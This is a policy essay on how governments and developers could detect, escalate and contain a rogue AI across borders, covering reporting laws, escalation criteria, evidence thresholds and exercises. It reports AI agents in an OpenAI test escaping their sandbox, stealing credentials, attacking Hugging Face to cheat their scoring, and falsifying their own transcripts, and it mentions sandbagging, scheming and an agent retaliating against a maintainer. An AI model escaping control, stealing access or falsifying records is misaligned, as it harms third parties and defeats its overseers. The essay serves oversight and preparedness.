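Suppose that the first cloud company in the three-country case tells the developer about the copies at noon on a Monday. By noon on Tuesday, copies have turned up in two more countries. If the incident qualified under all of these rules, the developer would have to notify New York by Thursday, the EU by Saturday under its limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, and California by the Tuesday of the third week under its ordinary limit. The copies might not qualify in California until they had hurt someone. A frightened developer might well report sooner, but a playbook also has to work with a slow or reluctant one, and these rules would let that developer wait days before reporting.

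The duty to report in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code also falls on the wrong company for this purpose. It applies to those who develop or provide AI models, but in the example the cloud companies made the discovery. A cloud company that was not itself a large AI developer would not have to report it under any of the three.

Shortening the deadlines could leave too little time for thorough analysis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advised against deadlines that short at a workshop in May 2026 (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, slides, 2026). Regulators could avoid the problem by asking for a brief warning within an hour or so, which might turn out to be wrong, and a full report once investigators know more.

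The Forum's slides also warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. They treat reporting as one-way communication after the event, usually from a company to an authority, and response as a real-time exchange between the people containing the incident and those it affects. Even if California received a report instantly, state officials would still have to work out whom to call in the other two countries.

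### China's emergency plans

China has gone further than the others in placing AI within its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should establish early warning and emergency response for AI.

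A national standards committee, TC260, then applied the four phases to generative AI in an emergency response guide, which it issued in September 2025 after a draft in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues call the guide China's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Under the guide, providers should prepare for incidents, act quickly when one occurs, and assess their response afterward.

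The guide has more of the five parts of a playbook than the Paris Call does. Its severity levels could serve as triggers, and service providers know that they must act. Its last phase covers recovery, though rebuilding a service is different from determining that a dangerous copy is gone. The guide might apply to an escaped model, since it covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. But it is meant for a company running its own service, and a provider could follow it faithfully and still have no way to reach servers abroad.

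Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. TC260's separate AI Safety Governance Framework recognizes loss of control as a risk, and its 2025 update added preventing it as a principle, but the framework is not binding. The researchers recommend that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to the safeguards they will apply if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a voluntary version with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can halt further development or release. The researchers compare such policies to fire-resistant building codes more than to fire escapes, whereas a containment playbook is like a fire escape because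 it is meant for use in an emergency.

### What companies have prepared

In October 2026 Axios reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers were privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. Tom's Hardware, relaying the report in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, compares these exercises to the Pentagon's nuclear war games and adds that many in the industry expect a major incident within six to 12 months.

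Private exercises can teach a company who should respond in an emergency, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious agents shows how much faster an internal procedure can be than a statutory one. But outsiders cannot judge whether the plans are good. A power company or bank that appears in a developer's scenario may not learn what the developer expects of it until an incident is under way.

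Companies share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose mandate has included this since its founding. They exchange details of weaknesses in models (such as ways around safeguards), attempts to break into or manipulate them, and worrying capabilities. In the three-country case, a developer could use those contacts to ask whether others had seen the same pattern of rented accounts. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it recommends in its slides that sharing information should not accidentally trigger a duty to report. That probably makes companies more willing to talk, but it also means a warning could pass among several developers before any government heard of it.

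### Who could give the order

Suppose the three cloud companies are in France, Canada and China. France and Canada have both signed the Paris Call, so each has a political reason to warn the other quickly, but neither has promised to act on the other's warning. China has not signed, and the new American channel would help only if it had opened and the United States, which has no copies of the AI on its soil, chose to pass the news along.

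The Paris Call, the US-China agreement, the reporting rules and China's guide do not name anyone with the authority to order containment in more than one country, or to settle a disagreement if France wanted to disconnect the servers and China wanted to keep watching them. Each government would have to rely on whatever powers its own law gives it over networks and data centers.

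## Triggers that move an incident from national to international response

An official in France, Canada or China would have to decide that the copies were more than a domestic problem before the three countries could disagree about who may order containment. A trigger for international escalation is a condition, set in advance, that moves an incident from national handling to coordination between states. Somebody must be able to observe the condition, officials in different countries must interpret it the same way, and it must occur early enough for other governments to act effectively.

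It is hard to find a trigger that appears early, is visible to outsiders, and is interpreted consistently. Deaths are visible, and countries count them in much the same way, but they come late. Odd behavior in a laboratory comes early, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give signs seen only in research or testing their own warning level. But these signs may be visible only to the developer, and two developers may interpret them differently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD blog post on discussions at the AI Action Summit, also notes that the different types of threshold have no universally accepted definitions.

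Gomez and colleagues developed detailed criteria for when to move an incident from national to international response, drawing on the EU AI Act, its Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the incident rules of other industries. Their long paper of April 2026 and the shorter workshop version, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, share one preprint number, so a citation of that number could refer to either.

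### Triggers that wait for harm

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

A trigger based on a breach of rights doesn't require anyone to measure damage. But a developer could hardly test for a breach during an emergency, because somebody would first have to work out which laws apply and what counts as breaking them.

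SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", not all of which have to meet these thresholds. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The second and third are stolen weights and loss of control, which count if they cause even a single injury. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

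Harm is a poor trigger for containment. It is hard to dispute, which makes it reasonable for a regulator who wants to learn from accidents or punish carelessness, but those best placed to raise an early alarm may not be able to observe it. A developer may notice that its weights have been stolen but can't see the damage the model later does, for example at a hospital. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) recommends mapping how each type of incident unfolds and who can observe each stage. For stolen weights, such a map would show that the first party to know about the danger usually can't confirm the harm.

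### Triggers that fire before harm

Public health had rules for escalating national incidents long before AI developers needed them. Under the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2005, a government must always notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of four diseases, without first assessing severity: smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread internationally and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, even if officials have not confirmed the cause.

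Nuclear accidents have a different rule. Under a convention that states adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, a government must notify other countries if radioactive effects could cross a border, however mild the accident is at home. This duty doesn't depend on the seven-level scale of nuclear accidents, which was introduced four years later and serves to inform the public. With a similar rule for AI, officials would not have to agree on how dangerous a copy was before warning other countries that it could spread.

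These precedents make a stronger case for early notification than for any particular AI trigger. A laboratory test can identify smallpox, but no comparable test shows that a model is dangerous enough for its theft to matter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also cautions against borrowing too freely from nuclear power and aviation, whose thresholds are precise and probabilistic.

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes a lighter trigger. If an incident plausibly has a foreign connection, officials would open a prearranged technical channel before anyone publicly assigned blame. They could use it to exchange limited evidence and clarify each other's intentions. A plausible connection is a low bar, but that seems acceptable because it only leads to a conversation between experts.

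### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues arranged their criteria as a flowchart. An assessor, who might work for a developer or a public body, works through the questions and stops as soon as an answer settles the outcome. "Escalate" means mobilizing other countries. "Alert" means sharing information or offering help, for example by telling other developers that a safeguard has failed. "Discard" means that no international action follows, although national authorities may still need to act.

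The assessor first decides whether AI was part of the cause, and records high, medium or low confidence in the answer. A doubtful case stays in the process while somebody investigates. Under criterion 2, the assessor checks whether the system belongs to an excluded field. A field such as defense could be excluded, but the published framework doesn't exclude any.

Criterion 3 contains the conditions for immediate escalation. A yes to any of these questions is enough, even if nobody has been hurt:

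- Has an AI given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon?
- Has someone or something extracted the weights of a model that, without its safeguards, would significantly increase the risk of misuse, and is containment still unconfirmed?
- Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down the system or network of agents?

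The paper borrows unconditional triggers from the WHO's list. It justifies them where there is little time to intervene, inaction is likely to cause severe and irreversible harm, and no single party can see both the danger developing and the damage it causes. Because the third question includes the word "confirmed", a developer's belief that it could shut the system down does not count as a reassuring answer, so uncertainty leads to escalation.

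Criterion 4 is the clustering rule. Several incidents that look minor separately may be parts of one large incident, so the assessor looks for earlier incidents or near misses with the same root cause. The time limit depends on the kind of cause:

| Shared cause | Example | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same model, training data or infrastructure | About 30 days |
| Contextual | Similar uses or the same affected group, across different systems | About 60 days |
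| Capability | The same behavior arising separately in different models | About 90 days |

The windows are longer because patterns take more time to notice when the reports come from different companies. If reports match, the assessor adds up the harm and treats them as a single incident. EU rules for financial companies already work this way, with a six-month window.

Criterion 5 concerns harm that has occurred. The assessor decides whether the harm belongs to a recognized category, such as physical harm, financial loss or damage to democratic norms, and then rates it on a five-level scale. A rating of level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") in any category leads to escalation. The thresholds are adjustable so that governments with different tolerances for risk can use the same flowchart. That makes the framework easier to adopt, but if each government chose its own thresholds, Canada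 could escalate an incident that France would treat as domestic.

Criterion 6 covers incidents that are below the severity threshold but may still be spreading. The assessor escalates if harm is confirmed in two or more countries. If harm is spreading along a path that crosses borders, the assessor escalates when containment needs action in another country or when the harm is irreversible. Otherwise, the assessor sends an alert.

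Criterion 7 covers permanent damage in one country that affects others even though the incident has stopped spreading. The researchers' example is a corrupted financial dataset that other countries' markets depend on. The assessor considers whether people can halt the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its earlier technical state, and restore the institutions and public trust it damaged. For each of these four layers, *D* is the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that layer and the two after it, because restoring a system requires control of it.

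The paper also gives a formula for the total impairment:

*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

Here *C* is the basic cost for each affected person or organization, *N* is the number affected, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new working state. The formula is only background for regulators. In the first hours, the assessor uses the highest value of *D* that fits the early reports. That value is above zero for almost any serious incident, so in practice the move to an international response would depend mostly on whether the incident crosses borders.

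Criterion 8 triggers an alert for a near miss if the incident would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers' systems or other countries. A near miss that could happen only in one particular system is not escalated internationally.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through the flowchart. Five escalated, two produced alerts and three led to no international action.

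| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| The chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Severity of the cluster |
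| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation for AI systems to learn from | Escalate | Severity of the cluster |
| Security researchers found an exposed database that gave access to AI agents' accounts | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No established AI role |
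| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not part of the cause |

The researchers classed only one of the ten cases under loss of control. In that case, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change in February 2026 to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent researched the maintainer on its own and published a blog post accusing them of bias and "gatekeeping".

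The incident drew only an alert for two reasons. The researchers judged that criterion 3 did not apply because the agent had stayed within its execution environment and its developer could still intervene. They also rated the harm at level 2 or 3 because it affected one person's reputation. The incident qualified under the near-miss gate because an agent retaliating against human oversight could do severe damage if many agents did the same. In a hypothetical variant, a surge of attacks on maintainers would count as a cluster and probably reach the severity threshold.

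An alert seems proportionate to a hostile blog post. The answer on control is less convincing, because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. It is hard to see how anyone could have *confirmed* that a developer could intervene without knowing which developer it was. Under a strict reading of criterion 3, this incident would have escalated immediately, so the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

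None of the ten incidents escalated under criterion 3, so the test gives little evidence of how well the immediate conditions would work. The researchers did try them on a variant of the ricin case in which an AI had definitely helped to produce the poison, and that variant escalated at once. The closest real example of agents escaping a developer's control, the break-in at Hugging Face, happened three months after the paper came out. In that case, the answer to the third question would have depended on whether OpenAI could still stop its agents.

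The test also revealed an inconsistency. Criterion 2 excludes no field, but the researchers discarded the military case under a military exclusion, even though they estimated its severity at level 5. They suggest that the framework could refer such cases elsewhere. The exclusion matters for a rogue AI because an agent that escaped from a defense ministry would be just as hard to contain as one from a company, and the ministry might be slower to admit it.

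The researchers chose incidents that would expose weak points, and no independent panel had decided the right outcomes beforehand, so the split of five, two and three is not an accuracy rate. They recommend exercises with policymakers, developers and the public to check whether other people would make the same decisions.

### Why incidents go undetected

According to Gomez and colleagues, three features of existing rules make developers likely to miss or misclassify incidents. Of these, the requirement for confirmed harm is the most serious for containment.

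The EU AI Act and SB 53 deal with incidents one at a time. Neither sets a minimum number of related events, or a period within which they must occur, that would make a series of small incidents reportable. If an AI took over a few servers at each of 40 small companies, every company might reasonably treat this as a minor security problem, and no developer or regulator would have a duty to combine the reports.

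The third feature is legal wording that nobody can test quickly, such as the EU's reference to breaches of fundamental rights. The researchers recommend choosing measurable substitutes in advance. They also found that their own framework's severity scale was of little use for manipulation and psychological harm, because its upper levels depend on tangible outcomes.

A fourth cause of missed incidents is that the necessary definitions and data often do not exist, which better wording would not fix. Public databases are too slow for an emergency. The OECD's automated monitor takes one to four days to process an event, and the AI Incident Database usually adds its entries weeks or months later. More than a third of recent incidents have no known AI developer, so nobody can check whether they involve the same model. Raters can also disagree when they use the same scale. In one comparison, a language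 model and human raters disagreed about severity in 20 percent of cases.

Governments also know little about one another's ability to respond. Part of criterion 6 is whether the affected country can cope, and an assessor cannot judge that during an incident unless somebody has already collected the information. In public health, 196 states report on 15 capacities every year. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar self-assessment for AI, from which other governments would at least learn whether a country had anyone on duty who could investigate a suspicious server.

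### The three-country case

When the first cloud company finds a copy of the model, an assessor can say that AI is involved but not that it caused the incident. Under criterion 1, the case continues with a note that confidence is low. Criterion 2 does not exclude the case.

There is no sign of help with a weapon. The assessor cannot be sure about the second immediate condition because nobody knows yet whether the weights were stolen. The third is met, whichever explanation is correct, once the developer says that it did not put the copy there and cannot shut it down. The case then escalates.

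The condition does not require copies in several countries, so France could warn Canada and China when it knew of only one copy, before the other two companies had found anything. That could be up to a day earlier than if it waited for them. But the developer and the cloud company would have to talk to each other first, because the cloud company can see the copy but only the developer can say whether it has lost control.

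Without criterion 3, the case would at most produce a near-miss alert, and even that is doubtful because nobody has averted anything yet. The clustering rule would combine the three discoveries, since they involve the same model within 30 days, but the total known harm would still be zero. There would be no severity to rate, no confirmed harm in two countries and no known permanent damage.

The third condition is too broad. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and cannot shut down the copies. Taken literally, the condition would make every such model an international emergency. The summary uses a narrower phrase, an AI system that "has evaded the control of its frontier developer". This would exclude ordinary downloads, but it might also exclude a published model that began copying itself from server to server, because its developer had given up control willingly.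 A usable trigger would have to cover unauthorized spread as well as lost control.

Escalating the three-country case could be a mistake if the careless customer came forward the next morning. The mistake would probably do fairly little harm, since each government remains free to choose its response and might have done no more than call its counterparts and preserve some evidence. This is the best argument for a low threshold for international escalation, but it does not justify an equally low threshold for disconnecting a data center.

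### Gaming the triggers and revising them

If triggers are published, a developer that wanted to keep an incident quiet could describe it in a way that avoids them, by insisting that it still had control or by calling an escape a test that had gone slightly wrong. Gomez and colleagues point out that under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a near miss depends largely on whether the developer considers it important, and the developer has the strongest commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

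An AI might also game the triggers. Researchers have observed models deliberately underperforming in tests and appearing compliant while pursuing other goals, so a trigger based on test results could miss the systems it is meant to catch. An attacker or an AI could also avoid the clustering rule's 30-day limit by waiting five weeks between thefts. In the Russian influence campaign, the link between incidents became clear only months or years later, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired window.

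Fixed numbers also become outdated. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but better algorithms could allow equally capable models to be trained with fewer. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for high-impact models has the same weakness, though the law allows officials to adjust the number.

The usual reply is that governments can review their triggers. The AI Act already requires an annual review of its list of banned practices, and Gomez and colleagues propose a similar review for the immediate conditions. Because their flowchart separates the questions from the threshold values, officials could change a threshold without renegotiating the questions. Reviewers would use evidence from incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to identify, refine and enforce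 red lines that would otherwise remain theoretical.

Review can update outdated trigger thresholds, but it works less well against gaming, because a developer that hides an escape also hides the evidence the review would need. Triggers are harder to game if someone other than the developer can check them. For example, a cloud company can report an unexplained copy of a model on its servers, regardless of what the developer says or how the model behaved in its last test.

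Even an annual review would leave gaps between revisions. The health regulations reduce this problem because a disease missing from the list still goes through the four general questions, which cover possible spread as well as actual illness. The later criteria of Gomez and colleagues are meant to catch whatever the immediate conditions miss, but they mostly depend on actual harm. A new kind of danger that had not yet hurt anyone would therefore trigger no more than an alert until governments added it to the list.

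## How much evidence to require before acting on a suspected rogue AI

Disconnecting a data center needs stronger evidence than calling another government, because it cuts off service to hospitals, banks and other customers who have done nothing wrong. The evidence needed for any measure depends on how much harm it could cause, how much it could prevent, and how quickly it would become less effective while investigators check the facts.

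### The break-even probability

Suppose officials believe there is a probability *p* that an uncontrolled AI is behind an incident. If they are right and nobody acts, the loss will be *L*. A containment measure costs *C* whether or not they are right, and if they are right it averts a fraction *e* of the loss. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting has an expected cost of *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is therefore better than never acting when

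*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose a rogue AI would cause a $1 trillion loss, and a shutdown costing $50 billion would avert half of it. Officials should prefer the shutdown to doing nothing if they think the danger is more than 10 percent likely to be real.

In practice officials can usually wait for investigators to find out more. If the alarm is false, waiting saves the whole cost of the measure. If it is real, the later measure costs just as much but averts less, because the AI has had time to spread. Call the fraction averted *e*₁ if officials act now and *e*₂ if they wait. Waiting has an expected cost of *p*[*C* + (1 − *e*₂)*L*], and acting now has an expected cost of *C* + *p*(1 − *e*₁)*L*. Comparing the two shows that acting now is better when

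*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / ((*e*₁ − *e*₂)*L*)

The left side is the odds that the danger is real. The right side is the money wasted on a false alarm, divided by the extra loss that a delay would cause if the danger were real. The formula holds only if the later action would still be worth taking (*e*₂*L* > *C*). Otherwise, waiting amounts to never acting, and the simpler formula applies.

The figures below are invented and assume a loss of $1 trillion.

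| Measure | *C* | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shutdown, AI spreading fast | $50 billion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Large shutdown, AI spreading slowly | $50 billion | 0.5 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Isolating one data center for a day | $200 million | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Suspending the suspicious accounts | $1 million | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01% |

Suppose that shutting down a slow-spreading AI and shutting down a fast-spreading one cost the same and would be equally effective if ordered immediately. Officials lose little by waiting to stop the slow one, so they should wait unless the danger is more likely than not, but they should act against the fast one at odds of one in nine.

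Officials need very little evidence to justify a cheap measure, even one that does only a little good. They also need less evidence for a reversible measure than its full cost suggests, because they can lift it once they learn that the alarm was false. If officials could end the $50 billion shutdown after one day instead of the planned ten, a false alarm would cost about $5 billion. The threshold for the fast-spreading AI would then fall from 11 percent to just over 1 percent. This assumes that systems come back as soon as the order ends, which may be optimistic for a power grid or a bank.

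### Where the rule fails

Nobody has a long record of rogue AI incidents from which to estimate *p*. Given the unexplained copies in the three-country case, two competent experts could estimate the probability that the AI had escaped by itself, one at 1 percent and the other at 30 percent. Both estimates are above the thresholds for suspending the accounts and isolating a data center, so the disagreement would not affect those decisions. But the threshold for the large shutdown is 11 percent, which lies between the two estimates, so the experts could not use the formula to settle whether to order it.

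The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If *L* were $1 billion instead of $1 trillion, the threshold for suspending the accounts would rise to about 9 percent, and isolating the data center would not be worthwhile even if everyone were certain that the AI was rogue. Someone eager to act could justify almost any measure by assuming a large enough loss. A playbook could make this harder by fixing the assumed loss for each class of incident in advance.

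Comparing acting now with waiting also assumes that waiting will establish the facts. Truby warned that investigators may never be certain of the cause. If more time would bring no more information, delay has no benefit, and officials should compare acting now with not acting at all.

The decision-maker may also bear only part of the costs or losses. A developer that would bear the full $50 billion cost of a shutdown but only 1 percent of a $1 trillion loss would save itself at most $5 billion by acting, so it would have no financial reason to act even if it were certain the AI was rogue. A government that bore only a tenth of the shutdown cost, because most of the affected businesses were abroad, would set its threshold for the fast-spreading AI at about 1 percent instead of 11. The formula gives a sensible threshold only if the decision-maker counts everyone's costs and losses, including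 those that are hard to price, such as deaths in a hospital that has lost its network.

### Warning levels

Officials see evidence, not probabilities, so a playbook has to state which evidence is strong enough for which step. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a scale of warning levels, adapting a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven "indicators", kinds of behavior that could signal a loss of control:

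- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- deceiving people
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorization
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drifting away from safe behavior over time

A documented case of one of these behaviors is an "indication". The level depends on where indications have appeared, how often and in what combination. Level zero means nobody has observed any indications, and there are five levels above it.

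| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
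| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The scale is modeled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels and, like them, describes general conditions. It could help an official judge a particular incident, since unexplained copies of a model would be more worrying if similar models had recently tried to copy themselves. But it doesn't give the probability that those copies are out of control, and it doesn't attach a containment measure to any level. The researchers also warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI may act too fast for people to intervene. If a playbook required level 4 before anyone acted, its plans would use a high *e*₁, but officials would get a low *e*₂.

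The levels can also conflict. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which suggests level 1, but the systems were real and belonged to another company. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of this and similar incidents, describes a worrying convergence of behaviors, including deception and unauthorized resource acquisition. Three indicators in a single case would be enough for level 4. The AI's actions and access seem more useful for deciding on containment than whether its developer calls the setting a test.

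### Attribution in RAND's exercises

Even strong evidence of an attack may not show who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which people tried to respond to an attack without knowing who was behind it. RAND ran the two-hour exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each time, different participants played senior members of the US National Security Council who had to recommend a response to the president.

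In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives.

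Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run was an official.

In the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forcefully to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that preferably included China. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further. Participants regarded these responses as mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help.

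If a rogue AI were responsible, mobilizing against China would waste money and also destroy the cooperation needed to contain the AI, which makes the loss in the formula larger. A measure like that needs strong evidence of who carried out the attack, as well as confirmation that it is real.

Participants therefore also looked for no-regret measures, which would be worth taking whoever was behind the attack. They suggested:

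- strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centers that might be compromised
- preparing plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

A no-regret measure needs less evidence because several explanations can justify it. Suppose investigators in the three-country case think there is a 5 percent chance that the model copied itself, a 30 percent chance that thieves stole it and a 65 percent chance that a careless customer is responsible. Suspending the accounts would help against both the AI and the thieves. Officials could therefore act on the combined 35 percent chance of danger without deciding between the two, although thieves might do less damage than a self-copying AI.

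Even a "no-regret" measure can do harm, since isolating a data center that turns out to be clean would still hurt its customers. Participants knew roughly what they wanted to do, but they asked for estimates of the economic and social side effects of emergency measures and doubted that the government could shut down particular systems without shutting down many others. They were more willing to take aggressive and disruptive action when they feared another attack, which fits the formula because a second attack would make delay more harmful.

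The exercises are good evidence that attribution would dominate a discussion among American officials. They are weaker evidence of how officials would behave if the cause stayed unknown, because the organizers told everyone the cause in the second turn. No one tested whether the no-regret measures would work. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants may be able to attribute the attack quickly, or may receive ready-made playbooks to criticize.

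### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 is a real case to compare with the exercises. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden "flag". It had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. The agents could not reach the internet directly, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. They used the store to post messages to one another and found ways to make it fetch things from the internet.

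The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What OpenAI staff had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The warning signs did not lead to an effective response |
| June 27 | Agents were using the store as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
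| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of the store | Took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
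| July 20 | The agents held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

Pausing the test on June 27 would have been cheap. To use invented figures again, if a pause had cost $100,000 and averted half of a $50 million loss, a suspicion of 0.4 percent would have been enough to justify it. The staff already had grounds for much more suspicion than that. They had confirmed that agents were misusing the store and moving through the network, but they did not recognize what this could lead to. More evidence of the same kind might not have changed their decision, so they needed a rule for how to act on the evidence they had.

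In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The company has not said how many similar alerts its staff investigated and correctly dismissed, so the incident alone can't show how often a stricter rule would have stopped harmless work.

The staff did act on July 5, but they restarted the tests two days later, after fixing the weaknesses they had found. The agents were back on the internet on July 8 and entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, two weeks after the decision not to stop the test. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although on-call responders had identified it on June 27. Evidence can therefore trigger a playbook only if it reaches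 the person who can stop the system.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did from July 7 to July 13, but not what the staff knew. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how a program would score their test so they could cheat on it. An outside investigator who saw only stolen credentials and copied data could easily have suspected a spy or a criminal.

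The agents also researched ways to falsify their own records, and they falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. An investigator who looked only at a transcript might therefore dismiss a real danger. The researchers' evidence is also limited because they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes, a small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from their data, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

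Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents before anyone knew whose they were. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it did so on July 13, a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Isolating the compromised systems was thus a no-regret measure in practice, although it was not the only reason the attack faded. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

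OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, unaware that its own agents were the attackers. The companies discovered this three days later, when they compared evidence. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and its own investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's server names. A developer may sincerely but wrongly deny that a suspicious AI is its own, so its denial should not be enough to end an investigation.

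The incident also shows how much more access AI agents can gain during a delay of a few hours. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. By 14:43 the agents had stolen a set of internal secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had broken out of an Artifactory container (an enclosed software environment) and had full control of the machine it ran on. OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

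### Pausing unless the alarm is false

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts. Automated monitors examine a model's actions and written reasoning, and they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

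The new rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, the responders let the test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it, but under this rule they would have needed a sufficient reason to let it continue. Nobody has to estimate *p*, which suits a measure with so little downside that almost any real suspicion would justify it. CISA's playbooks for US agencies similarly apply when officials cannot yet rule out a major incident.

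If OpenAI's 30-minute rule had covered the July 19 alert, responders would have had to pause the test by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents stole the secrets. But that alert came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its new system for monitoring models' reasoning and actions.

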